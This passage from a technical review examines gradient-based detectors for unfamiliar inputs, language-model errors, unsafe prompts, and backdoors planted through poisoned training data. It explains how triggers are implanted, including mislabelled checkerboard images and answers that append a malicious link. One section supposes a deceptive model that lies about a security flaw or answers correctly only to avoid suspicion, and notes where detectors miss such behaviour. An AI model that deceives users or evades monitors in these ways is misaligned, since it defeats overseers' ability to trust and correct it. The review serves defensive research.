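With the clean sketch, the checkerboard image scores about 2,000 times as high as the winged one, because three quarters of its squared gradient lies in directions the winged images leave unconstrained. Ten contaminated examples cut the checkerboard image's score by a factor of more than 20. It still stands out here because the normal images are all identical. Real images vary, and a score reduced this much could easily fall within their normal range.

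An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding examples to the training data, so a sketch of that data would include the trigger's directions among the familiar ones. Building the sketch from a trusted set avoids this, but the sketch then no longer describes all the data that shaped the weights. No one has shown that this approach works on backdoors; Sharma and colleagues tested SCOD on unfamiliar inputs.

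### The experiments

The experiments covered three regression tasks, where the network predicts a number, and three classification tasks. In the wine task, a network trained to rate red wines from their chemistry was given data on white wines. TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a wing camera, was trained on images from clear mornings, and the unfamiliar images showed clouds or other times of day. For CIFAR-10, the unfamiliar images came from TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

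The comparison methods included an ensemble of five separately trained networks and KFAC Laplace, which samples weights from a Laplace approximation that ignores interactions between layers. The simple baseline was the entropy (spread) of the output probabilities. In regression the network outputs a single number, so this baseline is unavailable and its AUROC is 0.5 by construction.

| Task | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | Ensemble | KFAC Laplace | Simple baseline |
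|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine (regression) | 0.966 | 0.963 | 0.870 | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Rotated digits (regression) | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.500 |
| TaxiNet (regression) | 0.995 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.500 |
| Digits, two classes | 0.983 | 0.985 | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| Digits, five classes | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| CIFAR-10, five classes | 0.908 | 0.932 | – | 0.920 | 0.922 |

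SCOD is most useful for regression, where the network doesn't output a confidence. In classification, its AUROC is at most 0.013 higher than that of the output's entropy, and on CIFAR-10 the full version does worse than entropy. The full version took 141 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 11 for the baseline and 840 for KFAC Laplace. Restricting SCOD to the last layers cut the time to 57 milliseconds and improved the AUROC.

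Sharma and colleagues suspect that early layers hold generic features that suit most natural images, so their curvature is little help in detecting unfamiliar inputs. But a sketch of fixed size becomes less accurate as it covers more weights, which could also explain the result. The experiment does not separate these two explanations, so it can't show that early layers lack useful information.

Another test by Sharma and colleagues is closer to the problem of detecting abnormal processing. The CIFAR-10 network had learned all ten classes, but the sketch covered only five, and the other five served as anomalies. Using the last layer alone worked best, and adding earlier layers weakened the signal. A sketch can therefore detect something the network has learned if the reference data leaves it out, as a trusted set would leave out a trigger.

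This may not require gradients. In the last layer, the score before the subtraction is the squared length of the features times Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ), the same measure of confidence that ExGrad uses. The subtraction depends on how the direction of the features compares with feature directions in the training data. As with GradNorm, an ordinary forward pass provides all of this, so only gradients from earlier layers could add information.

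### Projecting gradients onto familiar directions

SCOD scores the part of the gradient that lies outside the familiar directions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead kept the part inside them as a compact description of the input. They took the gradient of the energy score, which needs no label, and projected it onto a few hundred principal components, the directions in which training gradients vary most. A version that takes less computation projects onto the average gradient of each class instead. Standard detectors can then use the projected gradients in place of features.

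Training gradients concentrate in a few directions. For a CIFAR-10 network with 11 million weights, Wu and colleagues found that the part of the gradient outside 200 principal components was 8% as long as the whole gradient on ordinary test images and 87% as long on pictures of house numbers.

Their main result is for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Combining ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large values, with gradients instead of features reduced the average FPR95 from 30.7% to 23.0%. Adding the feature-based and gradient-based scores together reduced it to 19.6%.

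All of the improvement from gradients alone comes from Places, where the gradient version missed no unfamiliar images. On SUN, the other collection of scenes, it missed 45.3%, compared with 24.1% for the feature version. Without Places, the gradient version missed 30.7% on average and the feature version 29.8%. Wu and colleagues interpret the perfect score as a real difference in gradient space, but it did not appear on their other three networks, where the gradient version with ReAct missed between 37% and 57% of the Places images. Those networks are better evidence for the method, because gradients improved ReAct's average on all three, by 3 to 10 points.

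Finding the 200 components for CIFAR-10 took 14 hours on four graphics cards. Using class averages instead took about 20 seconds but raised the FPR95 from 21.6% to 39.1%. *GradPCA* (2025) also relies on gradients concentrating in a few directions, and acknowledges that this structure may not always separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. This structure arises in classifiers, so the method does not carry over directly to models that generate text.

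### Generative models

A generative model learns to produce data like its training examples, and many such models assign a probability to any input. The loss is then the negative log-probability of the input, so computing it requires no label. But the probability alone is a poor detector, because these models often assign a higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

In *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) started from the gradient weighted by the inverse Fisher information, gᵀF⁻¹g. For their model with 44 million parameters, F would take up about 7,700 terabytes, so they replaced it with a single scale factor per layer, which leaves only the size of each layer's gradient. Their detector learns the normal range of these sizes from held-out data and flags inputs whose gradient sizes are unusually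 large or small.

They compared the gradient method with a typicality test, which flags images whose probability is unusually high or low. On single images, the gradient method had the higher AUROC on 17 of 20 pairs of image collections for Glow, one type of generative model, but on only 10 of 20 for diffusion models. Some results were worse than guessing. With small ImageNet pictures as the training data and celebrity faces as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 0.30 for Glow and 0.36 for the diffusion model.

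Dauncey and colleagues defend using the gradient's size rather than its angle. In a well-trained generative model, the gradients of normal data average to roughly zero, so they have no typical direction to compare against. This is a good objection to measuring the angle from an average gradient, but it doesn't apply to SCOD. SCOD requires only that normal gradients stay within a limited set of directions, which they can do even if they point both ways along each one and average to zero.

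### Recent methods that avoid the full curvature

Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, used the gradient to alter the features, without using curvature. Their method computes the gradient of the predicted class's raw score with respect to the features, sets the 5% of features with the largest gradients to zero, and estimates the new raw scores. They argue that confidence in an unfamiliar image often depends on a few accidental features, so removing them lowers the energy score more for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, the method reached an FPR95 of 7.9%, compared with 13.9% for the best competitor. It takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

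The gradient may contribute less to this method than the name suggests. Gu and colleagues apply the method just before the output layer in most of their networks. If that layer is linear, as it usually is, the gradient of a class's raw score is the list of weights leading to that class, so it is identical for every image with the same predicted class. The ImageNet results also need checking, because several competing detectors have identical scores on two different networks, to two decimal places.

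*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of the loss on the new inputs themselves. For a CIFAR-10 network, the largest curvature in any direction averaged 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on similar but unfamiliar ones, and 3,417 on very different ones. The paper's detector, FOLD, uses the curvature with respect to the features instead, which takes less computation and can be calculated from the output probabilities and the last layer's weights.

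FOLD's average AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.872, compared with 0.863 for ReAct, the best existing method in the comparison. FOLD depends on an adjustment to the size of the features, and the best setting varies between datasets. When Park and colleagues chose the setting automatically from familiar images alone, FOLD's average fell to 0.862, just below ReAct's.

Work on gradient size also continues, and it has the same difficulty as GradNorm. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) applied gradients to models that predict traffic movement and found that unfamiliar situations produced larger gradients on one dataset and often smaller ones on another.

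### When low uncertainty is misleading

The Laplace approximation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the loss is shaped like a smooth bowl. Training usually stops earlier, and the Hessian can then have directions of negative curvature, which leave the Gaussian undefined. Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher information removes the negative values but does not make the bowl a better description of the loss. The approximation also covers only weights close to the trained ones, so very different weights that fit the data equally well, perhaps ones without a backdoor, do not affect the score.

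The full matrix is too large to use, so every practical version also discards some of the curvature. SCOD keeps a few directions, while KFAC treats each layer separately. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) describes how KFAC builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. Poor detection may therefore be due to the approximation rather than the Bayesian idea.

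Even an exact calculation of epistemic uncertainty wouldn't measure how unusual an input is. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the example of a linear classifier, which can't have high epistemic uncertainty about an input far from its decision boundary, no matter how much the input differs from the training data. All the plausible boundaries put such an input on the same side.

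A strong backdoor could have the same effect. If the trigger raised the toy network's probability for "airplane" from 0.9 to 0.999, the checkerboard image's SCOD score with the clean sketch would fall from 1.08 to about 0.01, because very confident probabilities barely change when the weights change slightly. Park and colleagues observed the same loss of curvature when features are large, which is why FOLD rescales them. If the training data contained many triggered examples, most settings of the weights that fit the data would implement the backdoor and produce the attacker's answer, so the uncertainty would correctly be low.

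## Grad Detect and wrong answers from language models

SCOD tries every possible answer as a target, which is not feasible for a language model because the possible answers are unlimited. Language models also make many of their mistakes on ordinary inputs. For example, a model may confidently give an invented answer to a simple trivia question, an error that researchers call a hallucination. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) tries to predict these errors from gradients. To avoid trying every answer, it computes the gradient against the same short reply for every question.

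### An earlier detector for unsafe prompts

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) had already used a fixed reply, "Sure", to detect harmful requests. It paired each prompt with that reply and computed the gradient of the loss on the word. In some parts of the network, the gradients for harmful requests pointed in similar directions, while those for harmless requests did not.

Xie and colleagues found these parts with only two safe and two unsafe prompts. They split the gradient matrices of Llama-2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, into about 2.5 million rows and columns. For each one, they averaged the unsafe prompts' gradients to get a reference, then measured how much higher the cosine similarity to that reference was for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. They kept the rows and columns where this gap was above 1. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the safe prompts' gradients there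 must point away from the reference on average. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients and the reference across the rows and columns they kept.

GradSafe was scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes the trade-off between catching unsafe prompts and raising false alarms. On ToxicChat, which contains real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755. Llama Guard, a version of the same model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, scored 0.635. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that overcautious models tend to refuse, GradSafe scored 0.936 and Llama Guard scored 0.889. However, GradSafe detects a property of the request, and a model can process a harmful request normally.

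### How Grad Detect works

Grad Detect predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or decline to answer:

1. Add a fixed reply to the question, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and compute the loss on the reply alone.
2. Run backpropagation and keep the gradient of one weight matrix per layer. This matrix, called the down-projection, is the last step of the part of the layer that processes each token separately.
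3. Beforehand, collect questions that the model has already answered and sort them into correct, incorrect and unanswered. Average the gradients in each group, layer by layer, to get reference gradients.
4. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between each layer's gradient and the references. With three groups, a model with 30 layers gives 90 numbers.
5. Pass these numbers to a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts the group.

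Unlike GradNorm's score, these similarities depend on the gradient's direction, not its length. The classifier is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It treats the layers as a sequence so that it can detect patterns across them. Training the classifier takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card and does not change the language model.

It may seem odd that a gradient towards "Sure" could say anything about a trivia question. Part of the explanation may lie in the errors at the output. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the model can begin its reply with only three words:

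| Model's state | Error at "Sure" | Error at "Canberra" | Error at "Sydney" | Cosine with the "Sure" direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (probabilities 0.01, 0.95, 0.04) | −0.99 | +0.95 | +0.04 | 0.72 |
| Torn (probabilities 0.01, 0.50, 0.49) | −0.99 | +0.50 | +0.49 | 0.82 |

The error at "Sure" is almost the same for every question, while the errors at the answer words fall on different words each time. The reference, which is an average over many questions, therefore consists mostly of the error at "Sure", and a question resembles it more when the model spreads its probability over several answers. So the gradient can partly reflect the model's confidence in its own first word, even though the target is unrelated to the answer.

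This is an inference from the formula, and it covers only the output, since gradients in earlier layers also depend on the activations there. But it fits Kamat and colleagues' finding that accuracy varied by less than 2 percentage points across all twelve combinations of reference group and reply.

### Results on eleven models

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Falcon3, Gemma-3 and SmolLM3 families. The questions came from TriviaQA (general trivia), SciQ (science exams), PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Another language model graded each answer against the correct one. They then balanced the groups, so guessing between two of them would be right half the time. They used half the examples to build the references and half to train the classifier, but do not say how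 many they set aside for testing.

Grad Detect separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86 and an accuracy of 71% to 78%. Even at an AUROC of 0.86, it ranks the correct answer as more suspicious in about one of every seven pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

Grad Detect predicted whether the model would answer at all with an accuracy of 94% to 99%. However, "Sure" and "Unfortunately" are close to the words a model uses to accept or decline a request, so their probabilities alone might be enough to predict this. Kamat and colleagues compared Grad Detect with other methods only on correctness, so their results don't show whether gradients help to predict abstention.

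The correctness comparison used TriviaQA. The AUROC ranges below cover all eleven models, and the times are for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose ordinary forward pass takes 45 milliseconds.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The model's own judgement of whether it is correct | 0.52–0.57 | – |
| Self-consistency | Agreement among 5 answers | 0.61–0.68 | 225 ms |
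| Activation classifier | Activations in the last layer | 0.69–0.77 | – |
| Confidence | Highest output probability | 0.73–0.79 | 47 ms |
| Semantic entropy | Variety of meanings among 10 answers | 0.74–0.81 | 450 ms |
| Grad Detect, last five layers | Gradient directions | 0.80–0.85 | 68 ms |
| Grad Detect, all layers | Gradient directions | 0.81–0.86 | 92 ms |

Grad Detect had the highest AUROC on every model, 0.05 to 0.07 above semantic entropy, and took 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary inference. But Kamat and colleagues report that processing 1,000 questions on a model of this size took two to four hours. That is 7 to 14 seconds per question, which is hard to reconcile with 92 milliseconds.

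### Do gradients hold information that activations lack?

Two questions that produced the same activations in every layer would also produce the same gradients, as with the dog and the cat in the last layer of an image classifier. So Kamat and colleagues cannot be literally right when they conclude that gradients provide information that activations alone do not.

The claim could still be true in a weaker sense if gradients make the information easier for a small classifier to use. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction between the information available at some point in a model and the information a particular detector can extract.

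The comparison with the activation classifier is weak evidence even for this weaker claim, because that classifier used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all of them. The classifier also scored below plain confidence on all eleven models, although Kamat and colleagues describe it in the text as better than every method based on the output. A fairer test would replace the gradients with activations from the same layers, average them by group in the same way, and train the same small transformer on the similarities. Kamat and colleagues did not report such a test.

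Labelled examples could explain part of the advantage over the other methods. Confidence and semantic entropy produce a score without any training, whereas Grad Detect learns from answers already marked as correct or incorrect. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of information from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, which Kamat and colleagues also tested. Each row of the table except the last adds a new kind of information to the row above:

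| Information given to the classifier | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the model's answer and 20 further samples | 0.871 | 0.922 |
| Adding the probabilities of the answer's tokens | 0.884 | 0.929 |
| Adding hidden states, the activations passed from layer to layer | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Adding what each component of a layer contributes to them | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| Grad Detect on the same model | 0.86 | 0.85 |

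On TriviaQA, a trained classifier that used only the meanings of sampled answers slightly outperformed Grad Detect. In Kamat and colleagues' comparison, semantic entropy, which uses the same kind of information without training, scored 0.80 on this model. Training may therefore account for much of Grad Detect's lead. The two studies selected and graded questions differently, so a difference of 0.01 means little. Liang and colleagues' classifiers also had access to the finished answer. Sampling 20 more answers is much slower than a backward pass.

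The fourth row is also relevant because Liang and colleagues classify Grad Detect as a method that observes the contributions of individual components. Adding those contributions to the hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.002 on TriviaQA and lowered it by 0.005 on PopQA. The experiment did not include gradients, but its results give little reason to expect much information about correctness beyond what the hidden states contain.

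Hidden states were most useful for detecting errors the model made confidently, where output probabilities are least informative. But every kind of information became less reliable as the model's confidence rose.

The useful gradient signal seems to be repeated throughout the network. On the largest Gemma model, accuracy was 77.8% with all layers, 76.8% with the last five and 75.6% with the first five. Kamat and colleagues say that the last five layers contain over 97% of the useful signal, which is misleading because the first five do almost as well. Backpropagation sends the error through all the later layers before it reaches the early ones, so these results don't show that the early activations already reveal whether the model knows the answer.

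### Hard questions and faulty answers

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes uncertainty about a question, which reflects how likely the model is to respond unreliably, from uncertainty about a question and answer together. Grad Detect measures the first kind, because its gradient depends on the question and the fixed reply, not on the model's real answer.

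If a model answered the same question twice, once correctly and once incorrectly, Grad Detect would give both answers the same score. The experiments avoided this problem because each model always gave its most likely answer, so there was only one answer per question. In ordinary use, models often choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can differ.

Grad Detect may therefore be measuring how hard a question is for the model. That would still be useful, for example for deciding when to look something up, but we would learn little from it about how the model reached its answer. PopQA contains many questions about obscure subjects, on which models make more mistakes, and a classifier could learn to recognize obscurity without detecting any fault in the model's processing. Comparing Grad Detect with a classifier given only the question's text would help test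 this explanation, but Kamat and colleagues did not make this comparison.

Other methods track the answer as the model writes it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measures uncertainty at the beginning, middle and end of a model's written reasoning, along with its overall trend, and uses 30 such features to predict whether the final answer is correct. Such a detector could respond to a mistake halfway through a calculation, which Grad Detect cannot do because it finishes before the calculation starts.

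### Other languages and other questions

Grad Detect's accuracy was similar on all four question sets, which Kamat and colleagues take as a sign that the gradients reflect hallucination in general. But they report no test in which the detector was trained on one set and tested on another. It could have reached similar accuracy by learning different patterns for each set.

Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, ran this kind of test on detectors that use hidden states, attention patterns (which show how much each token draws on the others) and output probabilities. They translated TruthfulQA into Arabic and compared detectors trained on Arabic answers with detectors trained on English ones. These are the AUROCs on Arabic answers:

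| Model | Trained on Arabic | Trained on English |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 |
| Aya | 0.760 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.706 | 0.667 |
| Ministral | 0.794 | 0.634 |
| ALLaM | 0.647 | 0.507 |
| Silma | 0.789 | 0.433 |

The detector for Phi-4-mini lost no performance, while the one for Silma did worse than random guessing. Even these results depended on rescaling the features separately for each language, which requires a batch of examples from the new language.

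Transfer between question sets in the same language was also uneven. Alansari and colleagues tested detectors on HalluScore, another set of Arabic questions. Training on the Arabic TruthfulQA instead of HalluScore raised the AUROC for Phi-4-mini from 0.570 to 0.718 but lowered it for ALLaM from 0.636 to 0.545.

These results show that a detector can work well within one set of questions without having learned a general sign of hallucination. The detectors did not use gradients, so Grad Detect may not fail in the same way.

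### A wrong answer is not a lie

Grad Detect learns from ordinary mistakes, which models mostly make because they don't know the answer or have absorbed a common misconception. A deceptive model may know the right answer and give a different one. Liang and colleagues similarly distinguish correctness, which compares an answer with the truth, from faithfulness, which concerns whether the answer reflects the model's own knowledge or reasoning. A sincere mistake is incorrect but faithful, and a lie is unfaithful even if it is true.

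Suppose a model knows that a piece of code contains a security flaw but tells the user that the code is safe. The question is easy for this model, so if Grad Detect responds mainly to difficulty, it will probably predict that the answer is correct. It would also have nothing to flag in a model that answers correctly during testing only to avoid suspicion, because those answers are correct.

An intention to deceive might affect the activations while the model reads the question, and so affect the gradient towards "Sure". But the classifier would not learn from its training labels to associate that change with deception. Deception probes are small classifiers trained on activations. They use labels for dishonesty instead, which are harder to obtain than labels for wrong answers.

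A mechanistic anomaly detector would have to work without labelled failures of either kind. One could adapt Grad Detect's similarities for this by building the reference gradients from trusted examples alone and flagging any question whose gradient points in an unusual direction. Kamat and colleagues did not test this version.

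## Activation gradients and the detection of backdoor triggers

Detecting backdoors is a more direct test of whether gradients reveal abnormal processing than predicting wrong answers is, because the experimenters know which inputs contain the trigger. Several backdoor detectors compare the gradients of individual training samples, or of individual words within a text.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

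An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering part of the training data, without controlling the training process. This is called data poisoning. Suppose the attacker adds a small checkerboard to some pictures of ships and labels them "airplane". Apart from the checkerboard, these pictures look like all the other ships, so the network can most easily fit their labels by treating the checkerboard as a sign of an airplane. After training, the network still recognizes ordinary ships but labels a ship with a checkerboard "airplane". In this example, airplane is the target class and ship is the base class.

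Someone checking the labels by hand could notice the mislabelled ships. Clean-label attacks avoid this by adding the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

A defender can try to clean the training set, which is a form of offline detection, or to flag triggered inputs at run time, which is usually online. A defender who flags inputs at run time may be using a model that someone else trained on data nobody can inspect.

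Every training sample has a label, which is the attacker's if the sample is poisoned, so labels are missing only at run time. A run-time detector usually uses the model's own prediction instead.

### A trigger buried in noise

*Poison as a Cure* (Chan and Ong, 2019) describes an early attempt to clean a training set using gradients with respect to the input, which measure how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. Chan and Ong reasoned that a backdoored network contains units that respond only to the trigger, and that these units need large weights to outweigh all the evidence for the base class. The loss should therefore be unusually sensitive to the trigger's pixels.

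In single images, however, the gradients were too noisy to reveal the trigger. Chan and Ong recovered it by combining the gradients of all the images labelled with the target class. They modelled each gradient z as

z = θμ + noise

where μ is a fixed pattern caused by the trigger, and θ is 1 for poisoned images and 0 for clean ones. If a share ε of the images is poisoned and the noise has variance η in every direction, the average of zzᵀ is

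Σ = ε μμᵀ + ηI

The noise makes the gradients vary equally in all directions, and the trigger adds more variation along μ. The gradients therefore vary most along the trigger's pattern, which can be found with singular value decomposition, a standard matrix calculation.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose μ has length 10 and the noise has a typical size of 1 in each pixel value, for a total length of about 55. The trigger then accounts for only 3% of a poisoned gradient's squared length. But along the direction of μ, the gradients of poisoned images average 10 and those of clean images average 0, with a typical variation of 1, so the two groups hardly overlap.

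Chan and Ong tested nine pairs of base and target classes from CIFAR-10, with 10% of the base class poisoned. The trigger was either a faint picture laid over the whole image or a single coloured pixel. Their method found 84% to 100% of the poisoned images, depending on the pair and the trigger, and wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of the clean ones. Activation clustering, which splits the activations of each class into two groups, found 6% to 97% of the poisoned images. Chan and Ong suspect that the poisoned and clean activations were too similar in some of the pairs where it did worst.

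The choice of target for the loss mattered here too. The trigger's pattern was strongest when the target was the base class, probably because the trigger is the main difference between a poisoned ship and an ordinary one. The defender doesn't know the base class in advance, so the method tries each class and keeps the one that gives the strongest signal. This identified the base class correctly in all 18 experiments.

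The method assumes that the trigger leaves the same pattern in every poisoned image's gradient. If the trigger changed from image to image, the method would have no single μ to find.

### From pixels to activations

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, moved the comparison to the layers inside the network. They observed that a backdoored network often gives poisoned and clean samples of the target class similar activations, since both must end up with the same label. The images themselves are very different, so their activation gradients for that label should point in different directions. Their detector, AGPD, looks for this difference.

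For a sample x with label y, AGPD takes the gradient of the raw score for y. In an image network, each layer consists of channels, which apply the same feature detector at every position in the image. AGPD averages the gradient over the positions:

g(x) = (1/HW) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_y(x)/∂hᵢⱼ

Here f_y is the raw score, H and W are the height and width of the layer, and hᵢⱼ is the vector of activations of all the channels at one position. Because AGPD uses the raw score instead of the loss, the gradient does not shrink when the network is confident.

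The toy classifier shows why the choice of layer matters. In its last layer, the gradient of the "airplane" score with respect to the wings, checkerboard and sky units is (1.1, 1.1, 0.5) for both images, because it is the list of weights leading to "airplane". Each of these units might take its input from a separate earlier unit, with a weight of 1, and output zero unless that input is positive. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so the gradient with respect to the earlier units would be (1.1, 0, 0.5) for the winged image and (0, 1.1, 0.5) for the checkerboard image. The cosine between them is only 0.17. The gradient's direction depends on which later units the input activates, which could explain why Yuan and colleagues found the clearest separation in the later intermediate layers.

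### How AGPD finds the poisoned samples

AGPD needs at least one clean sample from each class as a reference, written x₀ below. It works as follows, with cos(a, b) standing for the cosine between the gradients of samples a and b:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the activation gradient of every sample in every layer.
2. In each class, find the sample x* whose gradient points furthest from the reference's, and measure the spread of the class:

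   ρ = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (cos(xᵢ, x₀) − cos(xᵢ, x*))²]

3. Compare the classes. The anomaly score of class k is z = (ρₖ − median) / (1.4826 × MAD), where MAD is the typical distance of a class's spread from the median. Use the layer with the largest z, and treat any class with a z of at least 7.4 there as a target class.
4. Within the target class, score each sample by its closeness to the reference:

   s(xᵢ) = (1 − cos(xᵢ, x*)) / [(1 − cos(xᵢ, x*)) + (1 − cos(xᵢ, x₀))]

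5. Remove the samples that score below 0.05, find the new furthest sample, and repeat. The algorithm continues until no samples are left, then goes back to the point where the scores had stopped changing and keeps only the removals made before it.

If an "airplane" class contained only copies of the winged image, its spread would be 0. Adding checkerboard images would raise it to 0.83. The winged images would then have a closeness of 1 and the checkerboard images a closeness of 0, so AGPD would correctly remove the checkerboard images.

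The spread would be 0.83 whether the class contained one checkerboard image or a hundred, because when the samples form two tight groups, the formula gives 1 minus the cosine between the groups, whatever their sizes. This should help AGPD detect poisoning even when few images are poisoned. But a single unusual clean image could raise the spread just as much, so the method depends on the gradients within each clean class pointing in similar directions.

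Some attacks move every class to the next one, which leaves no clean classes for comparison. If no class stands out, AGPD instead treats any class with a spread above 0.3 as a target.

### Results on image classifiers

Yuan and colleagues used ten types of attack, with settings from BackdoorBench, a standard collection of attacks that researchers have also used to test influence-based detectors. The triggers included small patches, faint overlays, slight warping of the image, and patterns that differed from one image to the next. The attacks usually poisoned 10% of the training data, or 5% when the labels stayed correct. These are AGPD's average results:

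| Training set | Network | Attacks | Poisoned samples found | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 12 | 96.7% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG19 | 12 | 96.5% | 1.87% |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet | 8 | 99.9% | 0.14% |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG19 | 8 | 97.8% | 0.09% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet | 5 | 93.8% | 0.20% |
| Textures | ResNet | 5 | 99.6% | 1.43% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet | 3 | 98.2% | 0.35% |

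The CIFAR-10 rows list two all-to-all versions, in which every class is a target, as separate attacks. The weakest result was 79.6%, on traffic signs when the attacker generates a separate trigger for each image. On VGG19, two of the CIFAR-10 attacks raised the share of clean samples wrongly flagged to about 7% and 8%.

All these training sets contained poisoned samples, so the rates don't measure how many samples AGPD would discard from a clean set. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack has taken place also needs that number.

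AGPD requires little clean data. The main experiments used ten clean samples per class. With one per class, it still found over 90% of the poisoned samples for many of the attacks, though using more clean samples reduced false alarms. Clean images from a different dataset with the same classes also worked.

AGPD took about 5 minutes on CIFAR-10, while activation clustering took 1 minute and the slowest detector tested took over 3 hours. Yuan and colleagues warn that scanning every layer of a large model could require a lot of computation, and suggest searching only the later layers. The defender also has to train a network on the poisoned data before running AGPD.

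### Do the gradients separate better than the activations?

Yuan and colleagues compared the two directly with the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are more compact and further apart. They used the true division into poisoned and clean samples and the best layer for each type of measurement:

| Attack | Activations | Activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 0.529 | 0.664 |
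| Faint overlay (Blended) | 0.485 | 0.696 |
| Low-frequency pattern (LF) | 0.472 | 0.610 |
| Image-specific pattern (SSBA) | 0.497 | 0.623 |

The gradients also gave clearer groups for four other attacks. This is good evidence that gradients make the difference easier to find, but not that they contain information the activations lack.

SCAn, a complete detector that checks whether a class's activations look like one group or a mixture of two, found an average of 72.8% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet. This is far fewer than AGPD found, but the gap comes from three of the 12 attacks, for which SCAn found none. On the other nine it averaged 97.1%, slightly more than AGPD's 96.1%. Two of the three failures were on the all-to-all attacks, for which AGPD has a special rule. SCAn may have failed on these two because of how it identifies target classes, even if the activations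 contained enough information to detect the poisoned samples.

The third failure, on an attack called CTRL, is better evidence for gradients, because AGPD still found 99.8% of the poisoned samples even though poisoned and clean activations overlap. AGPD's advantage was also clearer on Tiny ImageNet, where it found over 99% of the poisoned samples for all eight attacks, while SCAn found between 47% and 64% for four of them.

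### Cleaning data for language models

For language models, the detectors examine example answers instead of class labels. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) presented GraCeFul, which computes the gradient with respect to the output layer's weights for each question and answer. It compresses these gradients, sorts them into two clusters and discards the smaller one. With 10% of the data poisoned, GraCeFul found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in three question sets and 87% to 89% in a fourth, WebQA, with almost no false alarms. A method that clustered the model's hidden states found all the poisoned examples but also discarded many clean ones.

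Discarding the smaller cluster fails if most of the data is poisoned, and it also removes good data when none is. In tests by Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, GraCeFul kept only 52% of a clean version of WebQA. Their own detector, GradSentry, scores each example separately and kept 89%. It measures how evenly the gradient is spread over different directions, using the 16 largest singular values σⱼ of the gradient matrix:

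H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16, with pⱼ = σⱼ / Σₖ σₖ

The result is 0 when one direction dominates and 1 when all 16 are equal. Poisoned examples had higher values, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model having to learn the task and the trigger at once. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of question set and attack. On WebQA, though, over 40% of the examples it removed were clean.

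Both detectors may be responding to the attacker's output instead of the trigger. In every attack, the poisoned answer was the correct answer followed by the same invitation to click a malicious link. The gradient of the output layer is a sum of outer products, one per token, so if the loss covers only the answer, it cannot have more nonzero singular values than the answer has tokens. A three-token answer can therefore score at most 0.40 on GradSentry's scale. If the added text brings the answer to 13 tokens, the maximum rises to 0.93, so high entropy could mean only that the answer is long.

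Other results fit this explanation. One attack used to test GradSentry had no trigger word and instead rewrote the whole input in the style of the Bible. GradSentry still caught every example, as expected if it detects the link. It also worked best on the output layer and poorly on the earliest layers, even though the trigger enters the model through those early layers.

Both methods compute their gradients before the model has trained on the poisoned data, so there is no backdoor yet for them to detect. They instead identify training examples that would change the model in an unusual way. This is useful for cleaning data but doesn't show that gradients reveal abnormal computation.

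### Finding a trigger word at run time

In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025) tested gradients on backdoored encoder language models such as BERT, which read a whole text and classify it instead of writing a reply. Their method, X-GRAAD, looks for a single token that dominates the model's decision.

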